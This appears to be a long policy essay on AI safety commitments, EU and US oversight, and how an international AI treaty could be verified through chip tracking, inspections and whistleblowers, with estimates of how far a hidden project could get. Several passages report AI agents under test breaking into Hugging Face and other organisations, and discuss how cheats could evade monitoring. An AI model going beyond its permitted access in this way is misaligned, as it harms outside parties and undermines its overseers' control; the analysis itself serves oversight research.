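In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous capability. The company promised to pause training if its safeguards were not ready for the next level. This promise was the clearest of its kind from a leading developer, and other companies wrote similar policies.

Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026. The company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits Anthropic to publishing a plan for improving the safety of its models and regular reports on their risks.

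Anthropic mainly argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which might make the world less safe. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone would not have helped anyone. The company had also found that it often couldn't tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold.

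Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, welcomed the added openness but warned that abandoning firm thresholds could let risk grow gradually, without any single moment that set off an alarm. A more basic criticism is that a promise to pause is most useful when competition gives a company strong reasons not to, and a promise to pause only when well ahead does not cover that situation.

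Anthropic is right that pausing alone lets rivals benefit without sharing the burden, but its earlier policy was supposed to hold anyway. The change was open and most resembles a withdrawal with no notice period, because Anthropic had written the promise itself and could rewrite it without anyone's consent. The earlier policy already contained a smaller exit, which allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

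Other developers have similar clauses. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. According to Google DeepMind's framework, some of its measures would benefit society only if other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's 2025 framework puts a model in the highest risk category only if that model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the category might no longer apply once a competitor had released a model with the same ability.

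A clause of this kind makes a company's promise depend on its least careful rival. If a company has four rivals, each with an independent 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is about 34%. If one does, the company may relax its own rules, and so may any others with the same clause. The conditions in OpenAI's version should slow this process, but OpenAI itself decides whether they have been met.

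The clauses also support the case for a shared regime. Developers who write them are claiming they would accept a limit if their rivals did. If a regime could reliably check the rivals, developers would lose their stated reason for relaxing their own limits, and it would soon become clear whether that was the real reason.

### Promises made in Seoul

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies that had published one, out of about twenty that had signed by then. xAI published only a draft by the deadline. It promised a final version within three months but did not publish it until August.

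Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best existing practice from all twelve would have reached 52%. These low scores suggest that a signatory could satisfy the pledge with a fairly thin document. They do not necessarily mean that companies broke the pledge, because the criteria are more demanding than the pledge was. They also do not measure whether companies follow their frameworks.

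Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring conduct by checking sixteen companies against the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. The researchers could count only what companies had made public, so a company that guarded its weights well but never described how would also have scored zero.

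The best-known failures concern safety reports that came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short report about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul promises. Google had called the first release experimental and maintained that it was keeping its commitments. OpenAI released a research tool in February 2025, about three weeks before publishing the tool's safety report. In April it released GPT-4.1 without one, saying that the model was not at the frontier. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a report about six weeks later.

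Whether these delays broke the Seoul commitments is open to argument. Signatories had promised to be open about how they applied their frameworks, but the text set no deadline for reports on individual models. Companies could also use the terms "experimental" and "frontier" to decide for themselves when a report was due. Anyone could see that a report was missing, and journalists soon noticed. A treaty could close much of the gap by defining the event that triggers a report, such as the first use of a model by anyone outside the team that trained it.

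A closer parallel to Volkswagen's behaviour involves a ranking unrelated to safety. In April 2025 Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 to a popular website where users compare chatbots, and it came second. Meta released a different version to the public, which later ranked far lower. Its announcement had disclosed that the tested version was experimental and tuned for conversation, so this was not straightforward deception. The site's operators said Meta had misread their policy, and they changed their rules. If a company tunes a model for a test that brings only publicity, overseers should expect it to consider doing the same for a test that decides whether it may sell the model.

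California has since turned part of the Seoul promise into law. Large developers there must publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Because developers write these frameworks themselves, they can gain a lot from unclear wording. In February 2026 a watchdog group called The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high risk for cyberattacks. The group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods.

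### What European regulators have found

The European Commission gained the power to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests to developers about safety, security and outside testing, and another to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the regulator. Some of those companies may not have been required to publish a summary yet, because the Act gives providers until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

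The hardest case so far began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained access to three other organisations during tests. The companies had not ordered these attacks, so they were not using their agents to evade a rule. The useful question for a shared regime is how much the overseers learned about the attacks and from whom.

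Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, said in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their incidents as the law requires. But she also said that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She attributed this partly to companies sometimes not knowing what their own agents were doing. Overseers who find an unreported incident will therefore have to work out whether the company hid it or missed it, and a dishonest company can claim to have missed it.

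Legal experts also disagree about whether the Act covers what happened, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The Act has exemptions for research, and the agents were being tested at the time. The Commission might still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek report based on Bloomberg's anonymous sources. The same sources expected formal investigations in December 2026 or January 2027, but the Commission said it had so far sent only requests for information. It had not announced that either company had broken the law.

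If the research exemption turns out to be broad, a developer could keep its most capable model in permanent testing. It could use that model to speed up its own research for months before the European rules on released products applied in full. A treaty meant to limit capability would have to cover models from the start of training.

The Commission has limited means of checking what companies report. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when the new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results.

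Fines under the EU's AI Act are large, but a company could still gain by breaking the rules. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For a company with annual sales of €20 billion, that is €600 million. Suppose that delaying a major model to meet a safety duty would cost this company €1 billion. By the earlier cheating condition, the fine deters the company from skipping the duty only if the chance of detection and a full penalty exceeds 1,000/1,600, or about 63%. The Commission can also order a model off the European market, which would cost the company far more, but a regulator will hesitate to do that over a late report.

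Politics may make the EU hesitate further. Soares recounts that after the EU fined Google €890 million under a different law, Donald Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. Iklé's problem applies here too, since punishing the violator would also harm the punisher. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for firm enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

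### The White House accord

The United States has chosen a milder approach. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of its text. The signatories agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and to prevent them from breaking into other systems. At each company, an internal team is to check that these controls work, an independent outside auditor is to assess them, and a board committee is to oversee everyone involved.

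The accord sets no limit on what a company may build. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that it also names no common auditor and no single method of testing. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, signing creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called the accord "morally binding". Meta signed although it had refused the European code, perhaps because the accord is less demanding and comes from Meta's own government. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the European code, are not among the accord's six signatories.

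The commitments became somewhat more definite on 3 December, when officials met the companies and the White House issued a statement. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the statement's contents.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
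| 31 December 2026 | Announce how they will introduce technical controls on their models |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates had not arrived in early December 2026, so nobody could yet say whether the companies would meet them. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the White House statement as promising "a roadmap and timeline" for the controls in the second item, so a company could meet the December deadline with only a plan. The standards due in January are internal, and each company might set its own minimum.

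A signatory that left would face very few legal consequences, but it would probably lose favour with an administration that buys AI systems and controls chip exports, and it would attract bad publicity. Its departure might also encourage Congress to act. The accord acknowledges that its steps may one day belong in law, and according to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 partly because of concern about AI and data centres. A company that stayed in but ignored the accord would risk being accused of deceiving the public about its conduct, which American consumer law forbids. Announcing its departure would reduce that risk.

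Few companies are likely to leave, however, because staying requires so little of them. Each signatory picks and pays its own auditor, and an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, although she runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter standards for them. An independent body that assigned auditors to companies and published the auditors' findings would remove most of the problem.

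### Evaluators inside the companies

A second set of pledges from the same month could give outsiders a closer view. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that AI companies embed outside evaluators. He committed Anthropic to doing this without waiting for others. ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment. Anthropic made this unilateral promise seven months after it had given up its promise to pause alone. The two decisions are consistent if admitting evaluators would reduce a company's lead much less than a pause would.

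An auditor under the accord may visit occasionally and see what the company prepares for the visit. An evaluator who worked in the building could watch a model during training and see how the company used it before release, a stage that European law may barely cover. The company would find it harder to show a resident evaluator one model while running another, though a company with several sites could still keep one out of view.

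It is unclear whether either company has let embedded evaluators begin work. The nearest thing to a precedent is METR's independent investigation, published in August 2026, of how OpenAI's agents behaved in the attack on Hugging Face. It gave outsiders a detailed account of a serious failure within about six weeks. But it began after the damage was done, the incident was already public, and METR depended on OpenAI for access.

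The value of the pledge will depend on terms that a short public promise does not settle. If an evaluator needs the company's permission to publish, the company can keep an embarrassing finding private. Some secrecy is legitimate, because an evaluator who moves between rivals could carry valuable methods from one to another. Neither pledge stops a company from dismissing its evaluators. If the contracts let evaluators announce their own dismissal, other developers and governments would at least get a warning, as governments did when North Korea expelled its nuclear inspectors.

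## What could reveal a hidden AI project

Evaluators who work inside an AI company can watch only the sites that the company lets them enter. To catch a developer like Cedar, overseers must search for undeclared data centres as well as check declared ones. At a declared site, they know where to put their instruments, and the hard part is measuring the right thing without taking the owner's secrets. To find an undeclared site, they may have to search a whole country. Overseers must do both tasks well, because a cheat will exploit whichever check is weaker, as Iraq did.

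Methods also differ in how much help they need from the suspected country. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten of them into those that need little or no access to it, those that need its approval, and those that work only if countries have agreed on rules about the hardware. A cheating government can refuse approval when other countries most want it, so a regime needs some methods that work without permission, even if they are less precise.

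### Chips and their records

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking AI chips rather than searching for secret data centres. A secret data centre may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at splitting one training run among several sites. Overseers could instead record each chip as it leaves the factory.

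After recording the chips, overseers would periodically check that the chips were still where their owners said. Baker and colleagues suggest checking random samples of chips from manufacture until destruction, perhaps exempting people who own only a few. If an owner has registered 50,000 chips and secretly moved 1,000 of them, inspectors who look for 200 chosen at random have about a 98% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.98^200). However, a missing chip shows only that the record is wrong, and some errors will be honest mistakes.

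Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost at once, according to Scher and Thiergart, but the inspected country would have to let them into its data centres. A chip could instead report its rough location by answering messages from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so if a server receives a reply within ten milliseconds of sending its message, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. This would spare owners many visits and reveal only a general location. But the chip proves its identity with a secret key, and MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 restatement of Scher and Thiergart's paper, warns that current chips do not protect that key well enough against a well-resourced attacker.

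Overseers would be most likely to miss chips that never enter their records. They would start with an inventory of existing chips, and some owners would leave chips out. The median estimate of chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 was 660,000 H100-equivalents. If overseers found 95% of these, 33,000 H100-equivalents would still be missing. A country with its own chip factories could also leave new chips off the books. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) suggests tracking the specialised machines that make advanced chips, so that overseers know where all the factories are.

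### Electricity, satellites and suppliers

A large data centre uses a great deal of electricity, gives off most of it as heat, and often has its own substation or a power station next door. Satellites can photograph the buildings and measure the heat without anyone's permission, and many governments already have access to such pictures. Electricity records would add detail, but utilities in the suspected country usually own them and may not hand them over.

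Neither source proves that a building contains computers, because many factories also use a lot of power. Baker and colleagues therefore place satellite images among fifteen supplementary methods that they consider too narrow or too easy to evade to rely on alone. Their main use is to help inspectors decide where to look.

A data centre also needs cooling systems, transformers and networking equipment. The companies that supply them could report large orders, and if those companies are abroad, overseers would not need the suspected state's cooperation. Such reporting would take little new research. But the equipment has many ordinary buyers, so an unexplained order for transformers is weaker evidence than an unexplained order for AI chips. A state that makes its own equipment can also withhold the records. Financial audits might reveal spending that a company's declared work does not explain,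 but a government that has ordered the violation can help to forge the accounts.

Most of the world's AI computing is missing from public information, even when nobody is evading a treaty. Epoch AI keeps a dataset of clusters of GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI. It estimates that in early 2025 the dataset covered 10–20% of the world's GPU clusters by computing power, and its website still gave that figure in June 2026.

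| Hardware | Share in Epoch AI's public data, early 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100s | 20–37% |
| Nvidia A100s, an older model | 12% |
| Google's own AI chips | less than 4% |
| Nvidia chips designed for sale in China | about 2% |

The share also varied among companies, from 43% of Meta's computing power to none of Apple's. Most of the missing owners presumably just hadn't published details of their computers, so a site that a government was trying to hide would probably be even harder to find in public sources. But Epoch AI did not use spy satellites or intercepted messages, so a major government should do better.

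The figure for China is the most worrying, because a serious treaty would depend on knowing what China has. It is also uncertain. Epoch AI separately estimates that it covered 10–20% of all Chinese computing power between 2020 and 2024, using another organisation's figure for the total. The two estimates measure different things, but the gap between them suggests that outsiders also do not know the total very well.

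### Insiders

OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's paper on Llama 3 lists 529, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. Baker and colleagues, who counted them, note that these lists probably leave out many who built and ran the data centres. A hidden project would also involve the officials who ordered it, finance staff, guards and suppliers.

A whistleblower programme would give employees a safe way to report a violation. Baker and colleagues propose regular face-to-face meetings between employees and overseers, which would make it harder for a government to silence anyone. The overseers could also pay rewards, but only after independently confirming a report, because otherwise people might invent violations. Employees interviewed separately might also reveal a violation by accident if their stories didn't match. States could set up whistleblower programmes and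 interviews quickly and without new technology, but the inspected state would have to let its citizens talk.

If 300 people know about a project and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. The chance falls to 26% if only 30 people know, or if 300 know but each is ten times less likely to report it. The independence assumption is also doubtful in a dictatorship, because the same fear can keep everyone quiet.

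Researchers disagree about how far to rely on insiders. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues consider them ready to use but are unsure how reliable they are, while Harack and colleagues think they are too unreliable to support an agreement on their own. History supports the more cautious views, since most of the insiders who exposed the Iraqi and Soviet weapons programmes came forward late.

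AI could weaken this method by reducing the number of people a project needs. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI engineering systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that developers could probably get the AI systems of the time to do this after a few years of research. MIRI was less hopeful in 2026, noting that AI systems still sometimes behave badly despite their instructions. A government could have engineers remove the refusing and reporting behaviour, but those engineers would then know about the violation and could report it themselves.

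### Intelligence agencies and challenge inspections

Intelligence agencies can recruit informers, intercept messages and break into computers without the suspect's consent, and the large powers already do all of this to each other. Baker and colleagues suggest that a third country might trust the United States to watch China, and China to watch the United States, because each has its own reasons to expose the other.

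Intelligence is hard for other members to check. A government may withhold its evidence to protect a source, and the mistaken claims about Iraq in 2003 give other governments reason to be sceptical. Intelligence is also incomplete. Harack and colleagues think it can give a good idea of a rival's investments in computing and power, but not reliable, continuous knowledge of what the rival's data centres are doing.

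A challenge inspection could settle many doubts about a suspect building, because inspectors can see whether it contains AI chips. The technology for such inspections exists, but the inspected state has to let the inspectors in, and it may object that a visit would expose unrelated secrets. Even if the treaty counts a refusal as a violation, the other members would not know what was inside.

The main limitation of inspections is that inspectors need to know where to go, which they must learn from chip records, satellites, informers or intelligence. They also need permission from whoever controls the inspections. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) relies on random and challenge inspections by the United States and China, but under the MIRI draft agreement each of those countries could block an inspection of itself.

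### A limit on memory

MIRI found in its 2026 modelling that its draft's threshold of 16 H100s leaves a gap because it counts only computing power. MIRI proposes adding a second limit, on memory. An AI chip has fast memory attached, which holds the model and the numbers the chip is working on. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of this memory, so 16 of them have 1,280. Under the revised definition, an owner would have to register a cluster that exceeded either limit.

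MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier model on unregistered hardware, and would force the evader to use five times as many sites. Each extra site means more payments and more people who could talk. These figures come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to scales nobody has tried, and MIRI had released only a summary of the research when it announced them in April 2026. MIRI concludes that such a project would be very unlikely to stay secret, but secrecy also depends on how many chips the first inventory finds and how many insiders report.

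A limit this low extends oversight closer to ordinary consumer hardware. Baker and colleagues avoid this problem by studying only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, so their favourable conclusions about verification may not apply to clusters as small as those in the MIRI draft.

### Checking declared data centres

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent methods, which they call layers of verification. The three that rely on people would help find undeclared sites as well as check declared ones.

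| Layer | What it would use | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records that chips keep of their own work | Some chips have the basic features | A state may be able to defeat them |
| Network taps | Copies of data passing between chips | Needs suitable devices and ways to analyse the data | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware beside the chips |
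| Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical measurements | Needs better methods and probably new devices | Imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who choose to report | Usable soon | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Staff who reveal something by accident | Usable soon | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Informers, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use | Others cannot easily check the findings |

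Security features in the chips could give the clearest view of how the chips are being used. With secure boot, a chip runs only approved system software, and that software could keep a record of every task. But these features were designed to protect ordinary customers, and they have a poor security record. Baker and colleagues cite a count by Intel of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own security technologies and those of its rival AMD. Manufacturers often cannot fix a hardware flaw after a chip is made, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Harack and colleagues add that nobody knows how to check a finished advanced chip for hidden changes without destroying it.

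For these reasons, both groups pay a lot of attention to separate devices, which can be much simpler than an AI chip. The two sides could design these devices together and take some apart to check them. Analogue sensors would work a little like an electricity meter. The owner would declare what its chips did. The overseers would re-run a random part of that work on chips they trust, then check whether the declared work accounts for all the power the data centre used.

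The precision this requires depends on how much computation the treaty allows. Suppose a declared data centre has 10,000 H100s and the overseers' measurements could be wrong by 5%. The overseers could then miss the equivalent of 500 chips running at full output. At the speed assumed earlier, 500 H100s would take about 46 days to perform 10^24 operations, the limit in the MIRI draft. They would need about 15 months to reach 10^25 and almost 13 years to reach 10^26. A 5% error could therefore be acceptable under a limit of 10^26 but too large under the MIRI draft's limit.

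Owners will also want to protect their models and data. Harack and colleagues propose using cryptographic commitments, which are short codes calculated from data. A code does not reveal the data, but it can later prove that the data has not been changed. Equipment in the owner's data centre would produce codes for all the work done there and send only the codes to the overseers. The overseers would pick some of the work to examine, and the owner would bring the relevant data to a neutral data centre that both sides had helped to build and guard. Computers there would check whether the data matched the codes and whether the work followed the rules, and only the results of these checks would leave the building.

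Some leading AI chips can already produce such codes through a feature called confidential computing, which keeps data hidden even from the operator of the machine. Otherwise, new networking equipment would have to produce them. Either way, somebody must build the neutral data centre. Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, but they know of no public solution to some of the security problems.

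They judge that states could not reliably verify rules on data-centre computing in 2025, but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. They think separate devices might take as little as several months to design, build and install, while new features in AI chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computers. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one type of separate monitoring device in under two years, and that most other methods need years of research. They argue that, until then, inspectors could often make up for missing technology if states gave them more access to data centres.

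The estimate of several months seems optimistic for a whole country. According to Baker and colleagues, precise monitoring might need a device for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. Each government would also want to check them for hidden spying equipment before allowing them into its data centres.

### What engineers have tested

The tests that Baker and colleagues cite are encouraging but small. In a pilot around 2024, the UK AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy tools, to run confidential safety evaluations on an AI model using existing security features. Anthropic took part willingly, so the pilot could not show whether the system would withstand an owner trying to deceive it. In 2023 other researchers demonstrated a way to check a developer's record of how it trained a model, but that test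 did not involve a hostile government either.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes a more complete system of network taps that engineers could in principle build from off-the-shelf parts. It is meant to be deployed within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. The system is still a design, and its author wants critics to look for faults on paper before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory.

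Most claims about how well these methods would work are therefore engineering judgements. Baker and colleagues reached their favourable conclusion partly by thinking of ways to evade each main method and outlining a plausible defence against each one. This is a sensible start, but a government with thousands of engineers may think of something they missed. They recommend that outside experts, and eventually intelligence agencies, test the systems by attacking them before states depend on them. Research funding has been modest relative to the task. In 2024, research on one leading family of monitoring devices received $4.1 million in grants.

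### Why a warning is not proof

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose overseers use satellite images and power data to screen 1,000 large buildings, one of which contains an illicit AI cluster. The method has a 90% chance of flagging that building and a 1% chance of flagging each of the others. On average it will flag 0.9 illicit buildings and about 10 innocent ones, so a flagged building has about an 8% chance (0.9/10.9) of containing the cluster.

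If the other members imposed sanctions based on a flag alone, they would be wrong about eleven times out of twelve. Inspecting every flagged building would take about eleven visits and give them a 90% chance of finding the cluster. To be useful, a warning system therefore needs to be paired with a right to inspect and enough inspectors to use it. The number of flags is almost no help in telling whether a country is cheating, because a country with no illicit sites would still produce about ten.

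A second method can replace some of the visits. If it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, a building that both methods flag has an 89% chance of being illicit. The chance of catching the real site falls to 81%, because both methods must flag it. But if both rely on the same electricity data, they will probably flag the same innocent factories, and the second flag will add little evidence.

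False alarms would also occur at declared data centres, where a mismatch might come from cheating, faulty equipment or an error in the overseers' software. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* warns that a cheat has less to fear from detection if it can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but that the agreement will soon collapse if the overseers treat every malfunction as cheating. The draft therefore calls for tests to learn what typical false alarms look like, and for a pre-agreed procedure that gradually reveals more information until both sides can tell an error from a violation.

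Baker and colleagues outline what such a procedure might contain. The overseers would first ask for an explanation. If the answer did not satisfy them, they could inspect the suspicious site or company more closely, for instance by checking more of its chips and interviewing more of its staff. They could then ask for information that the treaty normally protects, such as the code for a training run. In an extreme case, they could demand that the country switch off some or all of its declared clusters during the investigation. Such a pause would be very expensive for an innocent country and would not stop a run at a site the overseers had not found.

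## How large a hidden AI project could be, and how far it could get

A hidden data centre may do little harm if it is too small to produce anything dangerous. Two groups have estimated how many chips could escape oversight, and one has also modelled how fast a project using those chips would advance. Both groups rely heavily on judgment, and they have no real covert AI project to test their numbers against.

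### The AI Futures Project's estimate

The AI Futures Project modelled covert projects for its *Plan A* scenario, which came out on 9 July 2026 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The figures here date from that month. The team calls the model its current best guess and thinks more work could improve it a good deal.

In the model, China begins diverting chips a year before the deal starts, and the United States is as competent at carrying out the plan's checks as China is at evading them. The supplement on covert projects estimates with 80% confidence that China could then hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. American officials might suspect a violation long before they had such evidence.

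In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. Given that total, the model's interval for the amount diverted runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million, with a median of 1.5 million. The median does not account for the chance that someone discovers the diversion. The Chinese covert project in the scenario has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the total.

Other accounts of the plan use similar shares. Astral Codex Ten assumes 1.5% of chips stay hidden, slightly above the top of the interval. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an August 2026 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures team, put about 99% of AI compute in large data centres that their owners could declare. Even 1% of 200 million chips is two million.

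At the speed assumed earlier, 500,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations, the limit in the MIRI draft, in a little over an hour, and 10^26 in less than five days. A hidden project of this size could therefore exceed any of the training limits discussed so far. The team still expects it to be slow, because building superintelligence would take years of research as well as large training runs.

### How a year's work could take more than ten

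About half of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research, so a covert project with 500,000 would have 1/200 of the compute of open research. It could therefore test far fewer ideas, train far fewer successive models and run far fewer of the AI systems that increasingly help with research.

In the scenario, the pause takes full effect in early 2030, about a year before an unrestricted race would have produced superintelligence, but the covert project is not expected to produce it until around 2044. A reader asked why one year of work should take more than ten. The AI Futures Project answered that compute is a key driver of progress and that the covert project has very little of it.

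Whether that answer is right depends on how much compute affects the speed of progress. The team estimated that if the deal collapsed, ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the same relationship held in reverse, a project with 1/200 of the compute would take about 41 times as long. For several cases, the table uses this rough arithmetic, which is much simpler than the team's own model, to show how many years a covert project would need to do what open research could do in one year.

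| Slowdown for each tenfold cut in compute | 3 million hidden H100-equivalents | 1.5 million | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 12 years | 19 years | 41 years |
| 3 times | 5 years | 7 years | 13 years |
| 2 times | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |

The scenario's figure of about fourteen years is well below the 41 years in the top row, perhaps because the covert project can also learn from published research. The table suggests that the number of hidden chips matters less than how much research depends on chips. With 500,000 chips, moving from the top row to the bottom shortens the project from 41 years to 5. Having six times as many chips shortens it only from 41 years to 12 in the top row, and from 5 to 3 in the bottom row. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, because no one has run the same frontier research programme with 1/200th as many chips.

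A covert project would also fall further behind open development. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033. If the covert project gained no chips over those years and the share of the world's compute going to research stayed the same, the project's compute would fall from 1/200 of open research compute to 1/20,000. Its own work would not slow down, but its rivals would have much better AI. By the mid-2030s, monitored data centres would be running systems as capable as the best human experts. The team also expects new technology, including reliable lie detectors, to make everyone very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. An arrival in 2044 would then be too late, if the deal lasts and the lie detectors work.

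### MIRI's lower guess

A researcher at MIRI gives lower numbers. In a post defending the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the researcher warns that "nobody knows" how much hardware would escape monitoring, then guesses between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents.

The two estimates are closer than they look. Plan A begins around 2030, after several more years of chip production, while the MIRI draft dates from November 2025 and is meant to start as soon as governments agree. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents when the MIRI agreement began (an assumed figure), MIRI's guess would be 0.05% to 2.5% of the total, a range that contains the whole AI Futures interval. The two groups therefore seem to expect overseers to do about equally well, but with very different numbers of chips.

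The two figures also measure different things. MIRI's figure covers all the AI chips that overseers would miss, which might include pools of modified gaming cards and belong to many owners. The AI Futures figure is what one determined government could gather for a single purpose. A hundred thousand chips scattered among a thousand owners would be much less useful to a covert project than the same number controlled by one government.

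The lower part of MIRI's range looks optimistic. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which exceeds the top of the range. MIRI's guess can be right only if overseers find many of those chips. They might if the Chinese government helped, since many buyers are presumably companies using the chips for ordinary business. If the government wanted to keep the chips for a covert project, the overseers would find far fewer.

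MIRI expects the number of unmonitored chips to fall as some are found and others break, though its researcher knows of no good estimate of how long AI chips last. A participant in the AI Futures Project's online discussion thinks most fail after about five years of use. If half failed every five years, a project that began with 500,000 chips and could not replace them would have 125,000 after ten years. Wear would do the most harm to projects like the one in the scenario, which need their chips for well over a decade.

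### Algorithms that reach the covert project

The compute ratio leaves out better algorithms, which can make a small stock of chips as useful as a much larger one. *Plan A* requires companies to publish their algorithms, so a covert project could use them without stealing anything. In *AI 2040*, researchers come close to building AI that keeps learning on the job. The news immediately spreads around the world, which *AI 2040* acknowledges would be "a huge gift" to any covert project.

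Suppose better algorithms kept cutting the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, the rate cited earlier, and the covert project had access to every advance. After just under five years, its 500,000 chips would be as useful as 100 million had been at the start, because 3^4.8 is about 200. With 1.5 million chips, the project would reach the same point in just under four years, so tripling the hidden stock would save it only about a year.

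Slower algorithmic progress has a much larger effect. At half the earlier pace, the covert project would need almost ten years to make up the difference. If better algorithms cut the required compute by only 20% a year, it would need about 24 years. Of the assumptions considered here, the pace at which usable algorithms reach the project probably affects the result most. That pace also depends on something that inspectors at data centres cannot measure directly.

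This is why *Plan A* slows algorithms rather than compute. It also tries to steer companies towards advances that are hard to transfer. A new model architecture can be explained in a short paper, but a covert project could not easily copy a huge library of training exercises, software designed for particular hardware, or a method that works only with enormous amounts of compute.

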